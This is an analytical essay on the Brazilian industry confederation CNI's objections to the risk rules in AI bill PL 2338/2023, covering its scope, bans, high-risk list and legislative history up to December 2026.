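# The Brazilian industry confederation's objections to the risk rules in AI bill PL 2338/2023

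## The bill, its risk categories and CNI's part in the debate

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill that would set rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in every sector of the economy. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people, bans some uses and attaches extra duties to others. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it is now before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Manufacturers have taken part in the debate mainly through the Confederação Nacional da Indústria (CNI), the national confederation of industry. CNI accepts regulation by risk but wants the law to leave lower-risk systems unregulated, define the high-risk list more clearly and require fewer assessments.

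### The risk categories

The bill prohibits AI systems in its strictest category, excessive risk. Companies may build and use systems in the next category, high risk, but take on extra duties. Ronaldo Lemos, director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, gave health care as an example at a hearing transcribed in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). He complained that the bill treated all or much of health AI as high risk while the government's own AI plan was promoting it.

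CNI's *Agenda Legislativa da Indústria 2026* (2026), the confederation's yearly list of its priority bills, summarises the governance duties for high-risk systems in the Senate-approved text. These duties include documentation and records, safety tests and measures to prevent bias. High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment, an analysis of a system's effects on fundamental rights and the measures to reduce harm.

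All other systems have lighter duties or none. Generative and general-purpose systems have their own governance measures. In the version under debate in September 2024, some individual rights also applied to systems outside the high-risk list. Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body in Washington, objected at the same hearing that article 6 covered high-risk systems and any others with relevant legal effects.

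A company can determine a system's risk category through a preliminary assessment, which it carries out itself before using or selling the system. The Senate-approved text makes this assessment optional and offers regulatory incentives to companies that do it. A sector authority (a federal regulator of one field, such as health or telecommunications) can still require one.

The bill addresses three kinds of company. A developer builds an AI system, a distributor supplies it to others, and a deployer (*aplicador*) uses it in its own name. A factory that buys an inspection system and runs it on its own line is a deployer, and if its engineers write the software it is a developer too. The law would therefore apply to manufacturers that sell no software. For high-risk systems, the Senate-approved text divides governance duties between developers and deployers. Sector authorities would regulate,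 inspect and punish within their own fields. The national data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate them, issue general rules and oversee areas that no sector authority covers.

### CNI and its interest in the bill

CNI heads a three-tier hierarchy of employers' organisations. Below it are the industry federations of the 26 states and the Federal District, and below those are the industrial employers' unions. It belongs to the same system as SESI and SENAI, which run social services and vocational training for industry, and IEL, which connects students with companies. CNI lobbies openly and describes its mission as promoting the competitiveness of Brazilian industry by influencing the creation of a favourable business environment.

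Christina Aires, a lawyer for CNI, explained the confederation's interest in the bill at the September 2024 hearing. She said AI systems are already "softwares banais" in industry, ordinary tools that factories use to stay productive, and that without them Brazil could deindustrialise because it could not compete abroad. She added that many of these systems connect one machine to another, handle no personal data and never interact with a human being, while some help make products safe for consumers. According to Aires, manufacturers worry that the bill would impose governance obligations on such systems even though they pose no risk to fundamental rights.

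She also made a constitutional argument. The Brazilian constitution protects innovation as well as social rights, and the state pays for social rights with tax revenue from economic growth. On this view, a law that stifles technology would undercut the rights it is meant to protect.

The argument about machine-to-machine systems is reasonable, since a rights assessment of a system that adjusts a valve seems unlikely to benefit any individual. But it covers only some of the ways an employer can use AI. The 2024 drafts also contained rules on automated decisions that affect workers, where the people at risk are the factory's own employees.

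### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists in 2022 and later introduced its draft as PL 2338/2023. A temporary Senate committee on AI considered the bill together with several older and newer bills on the same subject. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the committee's rapporteur, the legislator who analyses amendments and drafts the text for the vote.

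The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the bill's passage, records the dates of the later versions. In November 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-president, offered a rival *substitutivo*, a full redraft meant to replace the existing text. Gomes filed his first report on 7 June 2024 and a new one on 18 June. The committee then held three days of hearings, and on 4 July Gomes presented the redraft that later sections call the July 2024 text. The committee was due to consider it on 9 July but postponed doing so.

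Public work on the bill resumed with a hearing on 4 September. On 28 November Gomes read out another substitute text, the late 2024 draft. He revised it on 3 December and again on 5 December, when the committee approved it. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December, with four senators on record against it. By then senators had filed 244 amendments, counting the committee's own substitute text. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

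Accounts differ on how open this process was. SEESP's *Nota Legislativa relacionada ao PL 2338/2023*, a note on an engineers' union's website, credits Gomes with a broadly participatory process that included 12 public hearings. Lemos, who had helped write Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, told the committee that far fewer people had taken part this time. He also said the Senate had released the replies to its public consultation only after someone filed a freedom-of-information request.

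### The Chamber, and the position in December 2026

The Chamber created a special committee for the bill, with Luísa Canziani as president and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled ten hearings between June and September 2025, followed by regional and international seminars. Ribeiro was to finish his report by 25 November 2025, and the committee was to debate and vote on it before the end of the year.

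The committee fell behind its timetable. The plan's last hearing was due on 9 September, but the committee held another a week later, which Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) summarised for the deputies in *Informação Técnica*. More importantly, the report was late. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still drafting the report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that Motta also wanted an understanding with the Senate first. That makes practical sense, since a bill the Chamber amends has to go back to the Senate.

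By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described him as keeping attention on the subject during the campaign. On 1 October, the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

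Since then, Ribeiro does not appear to have released a substitute text, and there appears to have been no vote. The evidence is thin, because it is only a lack of news in the weeks around an election. As far as is known in early December 2026, the Senate-approved text is still the latest version either house has adopted, and Brazil has no general AI law.

### Where CNI has stated its position

CNI spoke at two of the Senate committee's hearings in 2024. The first, on 1 July, dealt most directly with risk. It covered the preliminary assessment, the definitions of excessive and high risk, and the criteria for classifying systems. Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes, CNI's director of technology and innovation, spoke there alongside the software companies' association, the Brazilian AI association and a start-up founder, among others. No trade union or digital-rights group appears on that day's list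 in the Senado Federal log. The committee heard the union federation CUT and the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede the next day, in a more general session.

The second was the hearing of 4 September, on self-regulation and good practice, at which Aires stood in for CNI's president, Ricardo Alban. She spoke last of five, and began by agreeing with everything the others had said and saying that their concerns were exactly CNI's. This is some evidence that the objections extend beyond manufacturing, but it also reflects who the speakers were. Two of the other four came from Washington policy organisations, one of them a technology trade body, and all four criticised the draft.

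The Chamber's special committee received a request for a hearing on how AI regulation would affect competitiveness and innovation. Capital Digital (2025) reproduces the proposed guest list, which has CNI first, ahead of the Brazilian AI association, the central bank, the OECD and the export promotion agency. CNI presented on 12 August 2025, a day the committee's work plan had set aside for AI infrastructure, public funding and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules.

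CNI has also published its views in an annual legislative agenda since 1995. Alban handed the 2025 edition to legislators at a formal session of the Câmara dos Deputados, which published the transcript. AI was among the main themes of that year's *pauta mínima*, the short list of proposals with the greatest direct effect on industry, according to Congresso em Foco's *Setor industrial apresenta prioridades ao Congresso na agenda de 2025*.

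The 2026 edition puts PL 2338/2023 itself on the short list, the *pauta mínima*. CNI reviewed 10,774 proposals in Congress during 2025 and judged 1,254 of them relevant to industry. After 153 federations, unions and associations voted on priorities, 15 made the short list. CNI marks each bill *convergente* (it agrees) or *divergente* (it disagrees), with or without reservations. It marked the AI bill *convergente com ressalva*, meaning that it agrees with reservations.

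CNI calls the Senate-approved text more balanced, less restrictive and less bureaucratic than the bill Pacheco introduced. It welcomes the optional preliminary assessment, the focus of governance duties on high-risk systems and the larger role for sector authorities.

CNI's reservations go beyond the risk rules. On copyright, it wants developers to have access to material for training AI systems unless the rights holders restrict it. It also wants privately run databases to handle authorised access and collective payment. On penalties, it asks for a ban on overlapping sanctions, a right of appeal to a second level and a chance for companies to correct their conduct after a warning. It also wants conditions that attract more investment in data storage and processing.

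### The postponed vote of July 2024

Critics of CNI say it has lobbied on the bill as well as issuing statements. In late November 2024, Jonas Valente, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Helena Martins, a professor at the Federal University of Ceará, wrote in the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato that the Senate committee had tried and failed to vote on Gomes's report. They blamed lobbying by technology companies and CNI, along with resistance from the right and far right. Both belong to the communication-rights group Diracom, and their signed opinion article cites no document or witness for the claim.

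Brasil de Fato's own news coverage was more careful. An early December report listed CNI, Google and Meta among the sources of resistance to the bill, but attributed the July delay to a decision by the committee's president, Senator Carlos Viana. The official log entry for 9 July records only that the committee postponed the matter. Senator Marcos Rogério filed two requests that day, one to postpone the debate and one to postpone the vote. There is no record of whether anyone asked him to do so.

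That September, Aires said CNI looked very favourably on the pause because it allowed the committee to hear industry and society. CNI was using the time, she said, for a round of technical discussions with all its sectors. Her comments do not amount to an admission that CNI brought about the delay, so the lobbying claim remains an allegation, though not an implausible one.

Valente and Martins also accuse CNI of trying to remove the bill's protections for workers. They report that the draft of 28 November dropped most of the rules in article 58, including measures against mass dismissals and a guarantee of human review for automated decisions that affect workers. This matches what they say CNI wanted. But they also report that the federal government had shifted its position in the preceding days, as the economic and industry ministries joined the talks, and they suggest only that business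 was "possibly" behind those ministries. By their account, the government helped weaken the text, but CNI's role in the change is conjecture.

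## Which systems and stages the law should cover, and what it should ban

CNI objects that the bill covers harmless systems and starts to apply while engineers are still designing and testing a system. It has said far less about the outright bans, while civil-society groups have pushed hard for more of them.

### Machine-to-machine systems

Aires made the first objection at the September 2024 hearing, transcribed in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). Her argument has four steps:

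1. Much factory AI links machine to machine, with no human contact or personal data.
2. These systems pose no risk to anyone's fundamental rights.
3. Governance duties on them therefore cost money and protect nobody.
4. The law should deal with high-risk uses and leave out everything else, which is most AI.

CNI presented the same conclusion to the Chamber in August 2025. In the slides, *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema PL 2.338/2023*, Pastl Pontes (2025) proposed regulating only high-risk and excessive-risk uses. Pastl Pontes also asked for lighter rules for off-the-shelf software and for AI inside products that other regulations already cover.

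CNI's conclusion is much broader than its premises support. It wants to exclude "low and medium risk" systems, but the bill has no medium-risk category, so the exclusion would exempt everything outside the prohibited and high-risk lists. That would probably include a shop's customer-service chatbot, which deals with people directly. The first three steps of the argument support an exemption only for systems that affect nobody. To exempt the chatbot as well, CNI needs a further argument, for example that existing law already deals with the harm. Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer and visiting professor at the law school Faculdade de Direito de Vitória, made a similar argument at the same hearing. He pointed out that Brazilian law already forbids many abuses people fear from AI, such as impersonating someone with a deepfake, and suggested regulating the harmful uses instead of the whole technology.

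There is also a gap between the first two steps, because a system can affect people without interacting with them, for example when a controller on a city's water network fails. CNI's slides pair a detector of driver drowsiness with a mining truck, driver assistance in cars with an automated factory vehicle, and a lorry that nearly hit a child with a weeding robot. These examples seem meant to show one technology being used in very different settings, which is a fair reason to regulate uses rather than techniques. But some of the systems monitor people or put them at risk, since a drowsiness detector watches a worker's face and a lorry on a public road can kill someone.

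### What would still apply to a factory controller

The late 2024 draft, which Gomes presented in *Complementação de Voto*, would count a trained model that adjusts a valve in a plant as an AI system, even if the valve affects no person. None of the exemptions in article 1 fits such a model, because they cover private non-economic use, national defence, work done before a system reaches the market, and services that only store or carry data.

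Article 5 gives people affected by an AI system, whatever its risk level, the right to know that they are interacting with AI, to have their privacy and data protected, and not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination. If the valve controller affects nobody, nobody can exercise these rights, and article 5 places no burden on the factory. However, the draft defines an affected person as anyone on whom the system has a direct or indirect impact. If the controller also set the pace of the production line, the workers on it could reasonably claim to be affected.

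Article 17, by contrast, applies whatever the level of risk. It requires developers, distributors and deployers to guarantee the *segurança* of their systems, a word that means both safety and security, and to respect the rights of affected people. It leaves the details to later regulation. The factory would have to keep its controller safe and secure, which it presumably wants to do anyway, but it cannot yet know what proof a regulator might demand. Read literally, article 13 also requires all developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems, so whoever built the model would have a further duty, though a valve controller would need few such measures.

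So the third step of CNI's argument is weak against this draft, at least for the machines CNI talks about most. It was stronger in September 2024. Prado told the senators that the July 2024 text required a formal preliminary assessment of every AI system, with records kept for five years. The late 2024 draft made the assessment optional, and only for high-risk systems did it give people the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review.

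Courtney Lang, the technology trade body's witness, had wanted the committee to go further and delete articles 5 and 6. She argued that granting individual rights at every risk level assumes a serious danger that is often absent, and that companies might have to collect more personal data to honour those rights. Her second point matters for industry, because it would make little sense to start collecting personal data for a system that holds none. But Gomes's redraft of article 5 does not obviously require this for a machine that interacts with no one.

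The remaining problem is uncertainty, which the Chamber could mostly resolve with a narrower amendment exempting systems that have no direct or indirect effect on people. Companies would then judge for themselves whether their systems affect anyone, so a regulator would need the power to check.

The draft already offers industry another kind of relief by requiring regulators to create simplified regimes for innovation in production and projects that serve industrial policy, among other cases. According to a critique in Brasil de Fato, gaps in the 28 November text would exempt many types of AI system from key duties. CNI's factories might well qualify for a simplified regime, but they would still be covered by the law, with relaxed duties.

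### The definition of an AI system

The draft defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from data how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system must have some degree of autonomy, and its results must be able to influence a virtual or physical environment. This definition covers much industrial software, though it may not cover a controller that only follows an engineer's fixed rule, since such a controller arguably infers nothing.

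Senator Rogério Carvalho thought the definition too broad. His Amendment 147 would have limited it to systems whose model is too complex for anyone to analyse how it works. Gomes rejected the amendment because it could narrow the law's scope too much. His report gives no sign that CNI was behind the proposal.

The amendment would not have helped CNI's argument much in any case, because complexity makes harm harder to detect but is a poor guide to whether there is any. The law would still have covered a neural network that spots scratches on bottles, which is hard to analyse but mostly harmless. It would have excluded a simple, easily analysed points formula learned from old hiring decisions, even though such a formula can discriminate against job applicants.

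### When the rules should begin

CNI's second objection concerns timing. Aires told the senators that the confederation was worried by a law that, from its opening lines, regulates the conception and development of technology. She said the real question was when a company must comply, and that in Europe it must do so when its product enters the market. If the rules applied earlier, she said, borrowing a line from CNI's innovation director, a programmer would have to work with a regulator at their side.

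Article 1 of the original bill, as the Senado Federal published it in 2023, set rules for the development, implementation and responsible use of AI. According to Prado, the July 2024 text still applied during testing, when errors are expected and even welcome. He accepted that developers must prepare for the rules from the start, but thought it made no sense to punish a company for faults that testing is meant to find. Aires asked for the law to exempt the development of all systems before market entry, not only systems made exclusively for scientific and technological development. Her wording suggests that the July text exempted only the latter.

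Both speakers cited the EU's AI Act as the model. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law still applies to the exempt work.

The late 2024 draft came very close to this. Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real conditions. Those tests must comply with existing law, including the consumer code and the laws on data protection, the environment and copyright. The wording leaves some doubt whether the AI law itself also governs such tests, which would matter to a manufacturer trying out an inspection camera on a working line with staff around it.

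Gomes credited the wider exemption to Amendments 78 and 94, from Senators Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, which he accepted in part. He wrote that the exemption reinforced the idea that the law mainly regulates use. The exemption is close to what CNI had requested, and Aires said CNI had already raised the matter with senators. But Prado had asked for much the same thing, and Gomes does not mention CNI in his report as a reason for the change.

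Gomes rejected two amendments by Senator Izalci Lucas that went further. Amendment 137 concerned the prohibitions in article 13, and Amendment 141 concerned the opening words of article 2. Gomes described them together as taking conception, development and adoption out of the law. He argued that covering every phase of AI was part of a delicate balance between protecting rights, legal certainty and innovation.

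This reason is hard to reconcile with the exemption he had just widened. The most sensible reading is that a company can experiment freely, but once it launches a system, the law can require it to show how it built the system. For instance, the developer of a high-risk system must keep a record of the governance measures it took during development, which would be hard to do if it started only at launch.

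This also narrows the disagreement with civil society. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) argues that responsibility has to begin at conception and design, or the law will endorse continued structural discrimination. The argument has merit because the choice of training data can bias a system long before anyone buys it. A rule that applies at market entry can still address such a bias if the developer has kept the evidence. But it would not cover experiments on real people with systems that never reach the market, so the exception for real-world testing matters.

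The text now before the Chamber keeps the wider exemption, but CNI's 2025 slides still list regulation "from conception and development through to use" as an example of excessive scope. That complaint no longer accurately describes how the bill treats ordinary pre-market work, though the bill's principles and bans do still refer to development.

### What article 13 prohibits

The late 2024 draft prohibits the development, implementation and use of AI systems in these cases:

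- systems meant to induce people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights
- systems meant to exploit people's vulnerabilities in order to induce such behaviour
- systems meant to assess personality, characteristics or past behaviour to predict whether someone will commit a crime or reoffend
- scoring by public authorities that ranks people on their social behaviour or personality and unfairly controls their access to goods, services and public policies
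- autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action
- systems that make it possible to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, or that make it easier to create
- remote biometric identification in real time in places open to the public, with exceptions for police and court purposes

The last ban has broad exceptions. They cover criminal investigations with a judge's prior authorisation, searches for victims and missing people, serious and imminent threats to life, and people caught committing crimes that carry more than two years in prison. They also cover recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants and other court orders. Any such use must be proportionate and strictly necessary.

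The ban on development is hard to reconcile with article 1. If the law does not apply to development before market entry, a laboratory could arguably build a prohibited system as long as it never released it. A court might instead apply article 13 as the more specific rule. Gomes's rejection of Amendment 137 supports that reading, but the text would be clearer if article 1 made an exception for prohibited systems. Article 1 also exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban on autonomous weapons would apply mainly outside the armed forces.

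In Aires's testimony and the 2025 slides, CNI does not object to any particular ban. Aires told the hearing that a system is neither good nor bad and that the law should prohibit bad uses. Taken strictly, this would be an argument against banning the development of any system, but she did not apply it to article 13. The evidence covers only those two occasions, and CNI may have objected to a specific ban in private meetings or at the 1 July 2024 hearing on excessive risk, where it also spoke.

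Others tried to narrow the list. Amendment 131, from Senator Mecias de Jesus, would have deleted the ban on remote biometric identification. Gomes rejected it because these systems produce false and missed matches, particularly for already marginalised groups. Senator Mara Gabrilli wanted an exception for monitoring patients. Gomes accepted other parts of her amendment, but his list of exceptions does not include patient monitoring. His report does not connect either proposal with CNI.

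### The case for broader bans

The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of more than 50 organisations, wants article 13 to ban more. Gomes's preliminary text of April 2024 banned only the implementation and use of excessive-risk systems. In a joint submission on that text, the coalition and criminal-justice groups asked him to add development and distribution, arguing that a ban makes little sense if companies can still build and supply the systems in Brazil (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024). They also asked for a complete ban on autonomous weapons, which the April text allowed under human control. By late 2024 the draft covered development and banned the weapons outright, but it still left out distribution. As with CNI's requests, these changes do not show who persuaded Gomes.

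They objected most to facial recognition by the police. A camera that looks for one suspect has to scan everyone who walks past, so a court order for the suspect doesn't protect the other people scanned. The submission also cites higher error rates for Black people, especially Black women, and cases of police stopping the wrong person. In Sergipe, officers escorted an innocent football fan out of a stadium, and the state later dropped the system. The practical case against the technology seems strong on these facts, but we can't tell from a list of mistakes how often the systems fail or how many missing people they find.

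The Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, written for the Chamber's special committee, adds the legal objection that the exceptions would legalise much of what police forces already do, and that the bill does not specify a risk level or governance rules for those uses. The coalition would delete the exceptions and ban live biometric identification in public places "for purposes of public security". The present text bans the technology for everyone, with exceptions, but the coalition's wording, read literally, would no longer cover a shopping centre that identifies its customers for marketing.

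The Coalizão Direitos na Rede also objects to a change in the rule on child sexual abuse material. In the late 2024 draft, Gomes deliberately made the ban independent of the developer's intention. The text before the Chamber bans only systems whose purpose is to enable such material. The coalition argues that this lets a company offer a tool that produces it, unless someone can prove the company intended it to, and removes a reason to build in safeguards. Purpose is indeed hard to prove, but the earlier wording could have caught almost any image generator that a determined user can misuse. Developers' duty to take measures against prohibited uses partly makes up for the narrower ban, and the Chamber could strengthen that duty by specifying which safeguards an image generator needs.

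Finally, the coalition would move crime prediction based on personal profiles, and most emotion recognition, from the high-risk list to the prohibited one. It argues that faces do not reliably show feelings, because people and cultures express them differently. The ban on emotion recognition would apply in public and semi-open places, with an exception for supervised clinical treatment. Of the broader bans the coalition proposes, this one is probably the most relevant to manufacturers. Cameras that check drivers for drowsiness are safety devices, but they also draw conclusions from faces, and the coalition's wording does not make clear whether tiredness counts as an emotion.

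## How the bill defines high risk

The bill allows cameras that watch drivers for drowsiness, but they could count as high risk. Article 14 lists the high-risk uses, article 15 lets regulators add more, and article 16 divides the work of writing detailed lists among those regulators. CNI complains that the definitions are unclear, the list is open, and the bill does not properly state what the list excludes.

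### The uses on the list

Article 14 of the late 2024 draft, as Gomes wrote it, covers AI used for these purposes:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control and water and electricity networks
- decisions on admitting students or assessing their progress, and monitoring students for anything other than security
- hiring, promotion, dismissal and the evaluation of workers' performance and behaviour
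- decisions on who receives essential public or private services
- setting priorities among emergency calls
- helping judges to investigate facts and apply the law
- autonomous vehicles in public spaces
- helping with medical diagnoses and procedures
- police searches of large datasets for patterns of behaviour
- weighing evidence and predicting offences in investigations by administrative authorities
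- biometric systems that recognise emotions
- immigration and border control
- recommending and distributing online content on a large scale to maximise the time people spend on it

Several items apply only where there is a "relevant risk", for example to people's physical safety in the case of vehicles and medical systems.

The Senate kept most of these subjects. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) lists autonomous vehicles, water and electricity supply, selection exams, policing, health and education among the high-risk uses in the approved text. The wording may differ from the draft's because Gomes revised the bill again before the vote.

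Recommendation systems probably came off the list in those last revisions, though the evidence is indirect. They were still on it in a version that Gomes wrote after 28 November. That version can be dated because it rejects an amendment on which he had not yet given an opinion that day, according to the Senado Federal transcript. The news summary of the approved text does not mention recommendation systems, but it gives only examples. Brasil de Fato also reports that Gomes deleted a related test from the bill, which would have let regulators classify a system as high risk because it threatened the integrity of information. It attributes that deletion to a request from the opposition, not from CNI.

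Gomes narrowed the education item to systems that are a determining factor in selecting students or assessing their progress, so that schools could use AI freely for support and administration, but student monitoring stayed on the list. CNI has a direct interest in the item because it also covers admission to vocational training, which SENAI provides. CNI did not mention this interest at the hearings.

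### Probability, severity and the general exception

The bill classifies a listed use as high risk "taking into account" the probability and severity of its adverse effects on people. Senator Vanderlan Cardoso proposed this test for article 14 in Amendment 126. In *Emenda aditiva ao art.14, do substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338*, he argued that the law should not treat every use of AI in health or education as high risk. He compared AI to a blade, which needs strict rules as a surgeon's scalpel but hardly any as scissors for cutting labels in the same hospital.

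The comparison is persuasive, but the test does not specify who applies it. If companies do, an employer could avoid the high-risk label by arguing that its hiring software is unlikely to harm anyone. If only regulators do, every listed use is high risk until they rule otherwise. The draft refers to future regulation and sets no threshold. Senator Marcos Pontes's rival text would have scored probability and impact from 1 to 5 in a table that a committee would revise periodically. Someone would still have to judge what counts as a 4, but the scores would show companies how a regulator had reached its decision.

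Under a general exception at the end of Article 14, a use is not high risk if the AI is an intermediate technology that does not influence or determine a result or decision, or if it performs a narrow procedural task. The exception would probably cover software that sorts job applications by date, but not software that ranks the applicants.

Cardoso had asked for a much wider exception, covering any system that did not *exclusively* determine the outcome. That would have exempted the ranking software whenever a manager approved the shortlist. Gomes accepted Amendment 126 only in part. His reasons for rejecting Amendment 130 explain why a manager's approval might not be enough. That amendment, by Senator Mecias de Jesus, would have taken justice systems off the list if a human supervised them. Gomes replied that supervision does not necessarily lower the risk, because people may trust the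 machine too much to question it. If the data are biased, the supervisor may approve a biased result.

This argument is good, and it applies to a personnel office as much as to a court. It shows that the presence of a supervisor is weak evidence of safety, though supervision can still be useful. The draft does exclude systems that help courts with administrative work from the high-risk category, which partly addresses the concern about overloaded judges.

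### The infrastructure item

The first item on the list seems to contain a drafting error. It covers safety devices in critical infrastructure where there is a relevant risk of physical harm to people and interruption of essential services, "provided that they are not determining" for the result, operation or access to the service.

Read literally, this excludes the most powerful systems from the high-risk category, which makes little sense in a safety rule. A controller that autonomously opens and closes the valves of a city's water network determines how the network operates, so it is not high risk. Software that advises a human operator influences the outcome without determining it, so it can be high risk. Software with no influence on the outcome falls under the general exception.

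The "not" in this condition was probably left over from an earlier version, in which the condition was an exception. Cardoso's amendment exempted systems that did not exclusively determine the outcome. Courtney Lang of the technology trade body described a similar exemption in the July 2024 text, according to the Senado Federal transcript of the September hearing. The "not" should have been removed when the wording moved into the definition. If it is still in the text before the Chamber, deputies should delete it.

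The same item requires the danger to arise "in an illicit or abusive way". An ordinary software fault that cuts off a hospital's electricity is neither illicit nor abusive. CNI is right that the definitions are unclear, but here the lack of clarity would exempt dangerous systems as well as confuse companies.

### What CNI asked for

Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes, director of technology and innovation at SENAI, represented CNI at the hearing of 1 July 2024 on risk categories. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he spoke mainly about competitiveness. He said that the bill would block all the projects of a national research network on AI in manufacturing, but he did not say which article would do this, and a high-risk label does not by itself block a project. He also said that Brazil was by far the most restrictive of 37 countries on a map he showed, and he cited a paper that 650 business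 leaders had written with CNI about the bill's restrictions.

In September, Christina Aires said the developers CNI consulted had many doubts about the categories. She said that if the law used lists, they should be exhaustive, and that it should also describe what is not high risk, as Article 6 of the EU's AI Act does. She wanted sector regulators to work out the finer detail, since the risk depends on the use, the type of system, the size of the company and who develops it. In slides presented for CNI in August 2025, Pastl Pontes still complained of "generic definitions" of high risk and missing exceptions.

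CNI seems to favor an exhaustive list only as a second choice, if the law is going to use lists anyway. In July, its representative had said he agreed with every word from Pontes, who had just told the hearing that deciding in advance what is high risk does not work.

### The comparison with Article 6

The EU exception has a general condition and four specific cases. A system on the EU's high-risk list can escape the label if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if it does one of the following:

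- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a human has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- prepares material for an assessment

Ana Bialer, a consultant to the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, went through these cases at the July hearing. She complained that the Brazilian text let companies ask for an exemption without giving regulators any criteria for granting one. The late 2024 draft partly addresses her complaint. It copies the procedural case almost word for word, and its wording on intermediate technology covers some preparatory work, but it has no clear equivalent of the other two cases.

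Those two cases would help industry, but both depend on human work that the machine does not distort. A program that polishes the language of a finished staff appraisal might qualify in Europe, but it should not if it also suggests a lower grade. Gomes's point about excessive trust in machines is a reason to copy the limits along with the cases. The EU exception also never applies to systems that profile people, a limit the Brazilian draft lacks.

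CNI might not want Congress to copy the rest of Article 6. The version the EU adopted in 2024 also classifies AI as high risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, including some machinery, that need an outside conformity check. Brazil's list has no equivalent, so copying the whole article could bring in factory machines that the present draft leaves out.

### Applying the list to factories, farms and roads

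Pastl Pontes identifies the sources of the pictures in the slides but does not classify the machines shown. The answers below are therefore an interpretation of the late 2024 draft, not CNI's position or a regulator's ruling.

A drowsiness detector that only sounds an alarm in the cab is probably not high risk. The emotion item covers biometric identification and authentication systems, while the detector only has to detect that the driver's eyes are closing, not identify the driver. Tiredness is also not obviously an emotion. But if the employer stores the alerts and uses them to discipline drivers or decide who keeps a job, the system evaluates workers' behaviour, which is on the high-risk list. This applies to both lorries and mining trucks, because the employment item does not depend on where the work takes place. Senator Izalci Lucas's Amendment 140 proposed deleting that item. Gomes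 accepted other parts of the amendment but kept the item.

A guided vehicle that carries pallets inside a factory could injure someone, but it falls outside the vehicle item, which covers only public spaces. Workplace safety law would still apply. If the same software also measured how quickly each worker loaded the vehicle, the employment item could apply to that function.

The draft does not define "autonomous vehicle", which is one of the better examples of the vagueness CNI complains about. A self-driving lorry on a public road would almost certainly be high risk, since a mistake could kill someone. An ordinary lorry with automatic emergency braking is harder to place. Driver-assistance systems range from a warning light to software that steers for long stretches, and a manufacturer cannot tell from the text which of these make a vehicle autonomous.

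The SENAI director's examples mostly fall outside the bill's list of high-risk uses. He described a vision system that checks welds on cars, which matches none of the listed uses. He also described autonomous tractors for ageing landowners who cannot find workers. The list covers autonomous vehicles in public spaces, so it excludes tractors on private land, though it might include them when they cross a road.

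His hardest example was a robot that works beside people and tracks their pupils, sweat and heartbeat. It slows down when a person becomes nervous and speeds up when they relax. The robot responds to emotion but does not need to identify the person, so on a literal reading the biometric item does not cover it. A regulator might disagree. The project needed approval from a research ethics committee anyway, and the robot's purpose is to make workers more comfortable. If an employer kept the readings to find out which workers cope badly with stress, the case for treating the robot as high risk would be much stronger.

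### Who can change the list

Article 15 lets the SIA, the bill's name for the central and sector authorities together, add high-risk uses. It must consider the probability and severity of harm and rely on at least one of eleven criteria. These include discrimination, significant effects on vulnerable groups, serious risks to health and a lack of transparency that makes a system hard to control. Some of the criteria set no real limit. For example, one is the "degree of reversibility" of the harm, with no indication of which degree is enough.

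An earlier version also included large-scale use as a criterion for high risk. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the start-up Talisman IA, told the July hearing that this would let regulators label any model high risk just because it reached many people. Gomes later reconsidered and accepted Amendment 104, from Izalci Lucas, which removed the criterion. His stated reason, that most AI systems train on large amounts of data, was a poor one because the criterion concerned how widely companies use a system. Costa-Ribeiro's argument was better, though scale still matters when a system is harmful, since a biased hiring tool does more damage in a thousand companies than in one. Senator Mara Gabrilli had suggested counting scale only where there was a risk of harm, which would have met both concerns.

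CNI's representative praised Costa-Ribeiro's presentation, so the change fits a position CNI had endorsed. But Gomes attributes the change to Lucas's amendment, and neither Gomes's report nor Cardoso's justification for Amendment 126 names CNI as a source.

Under article 16, the central authority publishes a consolidated list of high-risk systems, and sector authorities decide which applications within article 14's purposes are high risk. The sector authorities' decisions prevail on technical matters in the markets they regulate. A company that disagrees with a classification can file a reasoned petition with its preliminary assessment. The draft does not specify whether the company must treat its system as high risk while it waits for an answer.

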